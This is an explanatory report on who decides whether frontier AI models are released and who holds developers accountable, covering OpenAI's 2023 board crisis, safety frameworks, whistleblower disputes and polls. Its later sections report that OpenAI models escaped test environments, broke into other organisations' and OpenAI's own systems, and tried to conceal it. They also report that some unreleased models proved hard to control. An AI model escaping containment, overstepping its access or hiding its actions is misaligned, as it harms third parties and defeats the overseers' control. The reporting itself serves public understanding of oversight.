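# Who decides whether a powerful AI model is released, and who can hold them to account

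## Who decides whether an AI model is released

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (led by Dario Amodei) and Google.

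Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, through a product, a paid interface or a download. In the United States, the company has mostly made that decision. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, and that companies and their leaders largely policed themselves. Congress still hasn't passed such a law, though several states have passed laws on frontier models.

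### Forms of release

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The forms of release differ mainly in who has the weights.

In a limited release, the developer gives the model to chosen users, either before everyone else or instead of them. In a public release, the developer opens it to anyone who signs up, through a product such as a chatbot or through a paid interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software. In both cases, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send in requests and get answers back. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US government order against its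 model Claude Fable 5. Switching a model off prevents further use but does not undo what people have already done with it.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. Users gain a good deal because they can study the model, adapt it and run it privately without depending on the company's goodwill or prices. But they can also train the safeguards out of their copies, and the company won't see how they use them. If the developer later finds a dangerous capability, it can remove the download, but existing copies will keep working and no court or regulator can recall them. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the result would be much the same, though nobody would have decided to release them. OpenAI's 2023 account of how it handled frontier risk, which Narayanan and colleagues analyse, listed keeping the weights in-house among its security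 measures.

### How a company reaches the decision

Companies differ in their procedures and revise them often, but the usual order is tests, safeguards, advice, decision.

At Anthropic, a group called the Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of the company's model, Claude, to find out what damage it could do. A red team attacks its own side's system to find weak points. Logan Graham, who leads the group, told CBS News that it concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that he also watches how much Claude can do on its own. Some developers also bring in outsiders, as OpenAI did in its 2023 procedure with independent specialists and the Alignment Research Center (now METR). Part of that testing was meant to detect signs that a model would seek power.

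The results alone seldom settle whether to release a model. Graham pointed out that the capabilities that let a model help someone make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that would help make a vaccine. So the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, installs filters that screen questions and answers, and monitors accounts for misuse. Testers then look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. The developer publishes its findings with the model in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

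An internal safety group compares the test results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The group then recommends releasing the model, releasing it with conditions, or not releasing it. The chief executive or a delegate normally makes the final decision, which the board of directors may review. How effective that review is depends on what the board knows and what it is willing to do. The strongest action it can take is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

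Almost everyone in this sequence works for the company, and the company can change the sequence. When OpenAI described its procedure in 2023, it had a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, and a "Superalignment" team that worked on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Narayanan and colleagues note that some of those provisions no longer apply and that the team has disbanded. They also note that the governance structure applied to decisions on deployment rather than earlier decisions on training, so the formal judgment came after the company had paid for training and had a finished product.

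By then the pressure to launch is at its strongest. A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival, and a new model's lead may last only months. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast". *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amodei spoke on a podcast in February 2026 of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work makes harder to bear. That same month Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic, writing that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". None of this proves that a company has released a particular model too early. Amodei has also said that Anthropic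 has delayed releases for safety reasons, at a cost of several hundred million dollars. If that is right, a company can resist the pressure, though a weaker competitor might not be able to afford the delay.

### Accountability, before release and after it

Accountability means having to give reasons for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. Each part has little effect without the others. A company that publishes a system card gives reasons, but if no reader can check the tests or stop the release, the company is transparent but not accountable. A customer who cancels a subscription imposes a consequence, usually without having heard any reasons. An outside tester may be an excellent judge but have no power beyond writing a critical report.

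Judging a model is perhaps the hardest part for outsiders to do, because they see so little. In September 2026 Altman told interviewers that OpenAI had far more capable models on the way, and said "Take our word for it" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Most people, including most legislators, had no way to check this.

Before a model is released, a board can refuse its consent, outside evaluators can report a danger in time for someone to act on it, and a licensing rule can require a government body's approval. After release, a regulator can investigate, a victim can sue, and a government can order the company to withdraw the model. Checks before release can prevent harm, but they delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and the people who run them have to predict what millions of users will do with a model. After release, regulators and courts can judge what happened,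 but usually someone has already been harmed. If the model's weights are open, a court can punish the developer but cannot retrieve the model.

Toner has a further objection to making release the main checkpoint. She told Axios that anything required before launch will come under pressure to happen quickly and could easily be rushed. A checkpoint at release would also miss how companies use their models internally before releasing them. Employees could misuse an unreleased model, or it could leak to an adversary. Companies also rely heavily on their own models. By November 2025, Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code, according to CBS News. A flaw in an unreleased model doing this kind of work could cause damage before any customer had seen the model. Toner would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

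### The concern about company control

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and gave this as a reason to regulate it. Rogelberg reports that when the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Altman expresses a similar worry in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, warning of a future in which a handful of companies or people control the technology and nobody else has a say in how it affects society.

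The strongest form of the concern is that whoever releases a frontier model exposes everyone to its risks, including people who never use it. Some of the harm has already happened. Anthropic has reported that hackers, who it believes were backed by China, used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. The people who bear such risks did not agree to them and cannot vote out the person who imposed them. That person stands to gain from the release and knows more about the model than anyone who might object. If the model's weights are released openly, the decision cannot be reversed. A drug maker has the same financial incentive and the same advantage in knowledge, but it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a new drug.

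Altman gave critics a concrete example in an October 2026 interview with Politico, when he said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the agency it gives people. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not give up those gains in exchange for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. However, he did not think the world should accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

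The general idea that some harm is acceptable is not outrageous. Societies accept deaths from cars and side effects from medicines, and a rule that allowed no harm would rule out every frontier model. The objection is about who decides how much harm to accept. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," and argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

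Altman was defending broad public access against people who would entrust such a dangerous technology to a single company and have it distribute the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". (An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the rules Anthropic proposes would apply only to frontier models.) A chief executive who withholds a powerful model is also an unelected person making a choice for everybody else, and reserves the model for the company or its chosen partners. So the concern applies to withholding a model as much as to releasing one, and a company cannot answer it merely by being cautious.

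The dispute is over whether anyone outside an AI company should be able to overrule it, and on what grounds. Electing the heads of AI companies would not settle this. Nobody elects the heads of drug companies or airlines, and few people mind, because public bodies set limits on what those companies may do and can enforce them.

### The case for company discretion

Those who would leave the decision with the company argue that it knows the model best. Its staff trained the model, designed the tests and saw where it failed. Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects at the time of the *60 Minutes* interview. A government office would need at least some of that expertise, and would have to compete for the same people against employers who pay far more. Toner favours outside oversight, and says it needs "a technically capable government agency" able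 to engage deeply with companies on how they build and test their models. An agency without that ability would either approve models without proper scrutiny or block them out of ignorance. But the company is also best placed to choose which information others see, so its knowledge is a better reason to make it hand over evidence than to let it judge its own case.

Delaying a release can also harm people. Amodei hopes that AI could compress a century of medical progress into five or ten years. If he is even partly right, people could die because a better model came a few months late, though nobody could identify them. Officials are likely to be too cautious, because they can expect a scandal if they approve a model that does harm but will probably hear nothing if they hold back a useful one. Companies lose revenue when they delay a release, which may correct for this bias or overcorrect.

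Competition also pushes companies to release models. If one company holds back a model and another releases something equally capable, the first loses customers and the world is no safer. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". President Trump makes a similar argument about countries, opposing a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The argument is strong in that case because a domestic rule does little to restrain a foreign competitor. Among companies under the same government, however, it supports a common rule. Each company can cite the others as its reason for not waiting, and a rule that bound them all would remove that excuse.

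Finally, governments can abuse a veto. Officials could use it to punish a company they disliked, favour a competitor, keep a capability for their own agencies or influence what a model may tell people. In June 2026, US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down, and researchers complained to Axios of regulation by emergency intervention. Governments may also use their power against people who want more caution. Austin, who is critical of company control, reports that Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development down. Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those who publicised an AI-run cyberattack of trying to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

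This last argument seems the hardest to dismiss, but it is a stronger objection to an unconstrained veto than to outside limits in general. A government body that had to publish its criteria, give reasons and defend them before a court would itself be accountable in the sense above. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI would give government the authority despite its present limited abilities, on the principle that a referee should not play for one of the teams. Toner would give full control to neither government nor the developers.

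### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Several polls touch on the question. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points; Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the answers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the October figures.

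| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How much trust in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, on AP-NORC | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
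| Labow, on AP-NORC | Which party would do a better job of handling AI? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Navigator Research | Which three entities do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |
| Navigator Research | More or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |

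None of these questions is about who should decide whether a particular model is released. Demand Progress, a campaign group, came closer a year earlier. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of 2,000 adults agreed that companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them", and 12% disagreed. That wording mentions no drawbacks, and in the published results the item follows one about AI that helps to build weapons or blackmails its users, which may have increased agreement. The Quinnipiac question is better evidence because it mentions a drawback, slower development, and support was still higher. It leaves out other drawbacks, however. In the same poll, 69% agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank that against safety.

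Distrust of the companies has not led to trust in politicians. Respondents preferred independent experts to a new federal agency by 15 points. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), another campaign group, people also ranked technology companies fourth among those who should determine how advanced AI develops, behind scientific organisations and national regulators.

What the public wants is clearer than how much it cares about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. However, more people now consider AI a priority. In an October Navigator Research poll, 21% of respondents put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus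 on, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

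## OpenAI's board, its chief executive and its staff

The first people who could stop a bad release are a company's directors, who can dismiss its chief executive, and its staff, who see a model before anyone outside does. OpenAI is the best-documented test of whether they can. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without shareholders' permission.

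### What the directors knew about ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board in advance, according to Toner, who was then a director. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

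OpenAI had some reason to think the launch of ChatGPT was minor. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, developers could already use similar models through OpenAI's paid interface, and the company called it a research preview. Few people there expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. But directors who learn of a release when the public does cannot judge for themselves beforehand whether it is minor.

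Toner's complaint about safety is more serious. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes her as saying that on multiple occasions Altman gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had, so it could not know how well they worked. *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two incidents involving GPT-4. In late 2022 Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the directors learned of it from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

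Altman said shortly after the podcast appeared that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. If Hagey's account is right, OpenAI had a safety check on GPT-4 that could fail without the board noticing. The directors depended on Altman for their information, and they learned of the failures only because one of them asked for evidence and another happened to hear from an employee.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

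Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* quotes Toner as saying that by October 2023 the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to dismiss Altman. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him: Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their public statement accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them but gave almost no other detail. Toner later blamed a gradual loss of trust and rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the board.

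The four directors had told hardly anyone beforehand because, Toner has explained, they expected Altman to undermine them if he had any warning. Secrecy let them hold the vote, but it also left them with no allies among the staff and no explanation ready when employees and investors demanded one.

The staff acted first. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) recounts that employees threatened to quit. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it too. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to ‘override’ the CEO’s model release decisions* (2023) relays an unconfirmed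 Business Insider report that employees used the letter as a bargaining chip. Toner has said that staff believed the only alternative to Altman's return was the end of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

Investors had no vote, but some pressed for Altman's return, including Thrive Capital, which was leading the share purchase. Microsoft had no seat on the board either, but it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. The offer made the staff's threat to resign credible, because they could continue much the same work at Microsoft.

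Nobody disputed the board's legal right to keep Altman out. But if the directors had done so, they might have been left running a nearly empty company while its researchers built the same models at Microsoft, which was not bound by the nonprofit's mission. Within five days of firing him, they agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

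Taylor and Summers then oversaw a review of the dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Others, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also doubted that safety was the motive, according to DailyAI. OpenAI responded to Toner's interview by saying it was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues".

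Toner's account is compatible with the review's main finding, a breakdown in trust. She says the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them, about safety among other things, but she doesn't claim that they dismissed him over a dangerous model. It is harder to say whether he deserved to be dismissed. OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the firm had about the GPT-4 approvals. The staff also had a case. They worked with Altman every day, unlike the directors, and the board could not explain its most drastic decision, which made it hardly accountable itself.

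### The board's power to reverse a release

A month after the dismissal, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. Under the procedure DailyAI describes, a preparedness team tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and rates each risk low, medium, high or critical. Only a model rated medium or lower is eligible for release. A safety advisory group reviews the ratings and sends recommendations to Altman and the board. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

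This dealt with part of Toner's complaint, because safety findings were now supposed to go to the directors as well as to Altman. But the directors' power to reverse a release decision is weaker than a requirement that they approve it, because the model comes out if they do nothing. To stop it, they have to take up the matter in time, understand a technical assessment and overrule a chief executive whose last clash with the board ended with three directors losing their seats.

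Directors also need someone to do the testing, as few could assess a frontier model themselves. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Several experts also think that models which broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 may have reached a level of risk at which the company's own policy called for a temporary pause in their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

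### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI dropped that plan after pressure from Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

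Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the new structure on a set of conditions. The main ones on safety appear both in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
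- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
- The committee may require safety measures and can go as far as stopping a release, including that of a model which OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
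- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve on its board alone.

The fourth condition matters most here, because it lets the committee stop a model that passes OpenAI's thresholds, which the company writes itself and could loosen. California's terms go further than the 2023 power of reversal by requiring a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI's board had already set out the committee's authority in a resolution of September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as existing practice. But OpenAI can no longer take these powers away quietly, since it must now give Bonta advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

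The agreement also lets Bonta enforce it from outside OpenAI. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. He is entitled to 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain structural changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the company, and he can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense.

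Neither attorney general gained the power to halt a release. OpenAI must give them advance notice of changes to its structure and governance, but it can launch a model without telling either office first. It also did not promise to publish the committee's decisions or reasons. The nonprofit keeps control of the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board could choose to give up.

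Critics of the restructuring had mixed views of the conditions. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement and singled out the power to halt a release. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise the campaign, also welcomed that power, but pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit and the company then had the same directors, apart from Kolter. The nonprofit's directors would have had to remove themselves to use their power to remove the company's directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The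 Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. The dismissal of Altman was arguably a failed attempt to do so.

There seems to be no public report of the committee ever halting a release. OpenAI has held models back, but it has presented those decisions as the company's own. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it chose not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have pressed for either decision in private, and managers may be more careful because they know it could intervene. But as long as its decisions stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether it agrees with management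 or defers to it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Under the original plan, the share they elect was to grow to a majority. On paper this is weaker than the power of OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints every director of the company. The trustees have no stated power to stop a particular release and would have to work through the directors they choose. Under the 2023 terms, which predate Anthropic's stock-market listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees have one advantage over OpenAI's nonprofit directors as of October 2025, because they are a separate group from the board they are meant to watch. But they would face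 the same difficulty as OpenAI's board in 2023 if the staff and the main investors sided with the chief executive.

### Non-disparagement terms and the "right to warn"

In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated the board when nearly all of them acted together. But employees who want to slow a release are usually a minority, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit terms made it expensive for them to speak out after leaving.

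In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

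Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that Sutskever left OpenAI that month, during the controversy, followed by Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, and other safety staff. In June, 13 people, nearly all current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The Verge lists the letter's four principles: companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism, should provide a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns, should let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, and should not retaliate against whistleblowers. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to organise the letter, said that several current employees had endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI responded that it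 was proud of its safety record.

Companies have legitimate secrets. Details of a security weakness could help a thief, and an employee who thinks a model is dangerous may be wrong. The signatories allowed for this by asking for protection in disclosing confidential information about risks only where other ways of raising the concern had failed. The letter was not binding, but lawmakers in several places have since given AI whistleblowers legal protection. Most of OpenAI's staff probably did not share the signatories' view of the company. Platformer wrote at the time that most seemed content and that the new board had stood by Altman.

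### Staff warnings before the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restricted test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into OpenAI's own network and in some cases tried to conceal what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), and nobody had instructed them to do any of this.

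Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI then added no further security measures. The New York Times reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026), which drew on the messages.

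*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times investigation, gives OpenAI's reply at more length. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said OpenAI took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted promptly on weaknesses that outside researchers reported. He conceded that the company had to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. OpenAI acknowledged in its own account of the break-ins, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May and that some early signals should have prompted a quicker response.

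The emails are stronger evidence than most complaints from inside AI companies, because reporters read them instead of relying on anyone's memory. They directly link a safety decision to a release date. The claim that OpenAI took no further precautions depends on the word of the two employees, whom the Times did not name. The emails also don't prove that closer monitoring, which the employees had asked for, would have prevented the break-ins.

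Yang notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had each disclosed similar incidents, in which their own models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. But OpenAI's security problems may be long-standing. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people told Reuters staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch.

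The Times investigation also makes it less clear whom the board should be checking. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. A board that questioned only the chief executive might never have heard about the emails, even if he answered honestly.

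### Resignations and dismissals

Staff had more influence after the break-ins. A petition called Pacing the Frontier, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, had shown wide support inside the company for slowing down. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, it gave its researchers' security concerns as the reason. OpenAI's safety record was under worldwide scrutiny by then, so it is hard to know whether the same concerns would have delayed a model in the spring.

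Within days OpenAI was in conflict with some of its safety staff. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". He objected to its practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. The lawsuits over GPT-4o, an earlier model, concern harm of the kind he describes, which came to light only after release. The company defends gradual release on the grounds that ordinary use reveals problems that tests miss, and that it is better to find them while models are still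 fairly weak, which Robinson says they no longer are.

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*, 2026).

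Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the break-ins. According to the letter, he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been discussing common safety commitments with other companies, and said that board members and senior executives knew about this. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and opened a sensitive message by accident, which she says she reported within minutes.

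Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are defending their own conduct. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the effect on other staff could be the same. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules on working with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed independent evaluators in the company. They sent their letter to the one committee that can halt a release, which can use that power well only if someone tells it when a model is dangerous.

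### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that safety doubts among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had spread well beyond a few dissenters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that their company can safely release its strongest internal models, which have proved difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said their executives were out of touch with the risks.

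The sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, and neither company denied that the debate was happening. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

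One proposal under discussion is for companies to keep their most capable models internal and sell only products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, known only as "Model 2", for coding and generating data, and that the company had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described such exploratory models as a standard part of its research.

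If OpenAI kept a model for internal use, customers and independent researchers could not use it and find its flaws. The company's own staff would be almost the only people able to notice a problem, so the directors would depend on them even more than they do now. OpenAI's safety committee oversees development as well as deployment, and could presumably demand precautions for an internal model. But the strongest power specified in the attorneys general's conditions is the power to halt a release, which does not help with a model the company never intends to release.

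## Anthropic's scaling policy and the rules companies write for themselves

Directors or employees who want to stop a release need a standard to judge the model by, preferably one the company accepted before it had a finished product to sell. A safety framework can provide one. In it, the company names a dangerous capability (the threshold), a test for whether a model has it, and a safeguard that must be ready by the time a model does. The company also promises not to release the model if the safeguard is missing. Without that promise, the company has to test for the capability but can release the model whatever the result.

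Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. In the February 2026 revision, it dropped the general promise to hold back.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that might give some information about bioweapons but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, or if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists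 were unlikely to steal them. No one could use the model until experts had attacked its safeguards and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. Because a model could gain a dangerous capability between tests, Anthropic aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from that capability.

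Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it added in a footnote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global disaster, and Anthropic would consult governments before invoking this exception.

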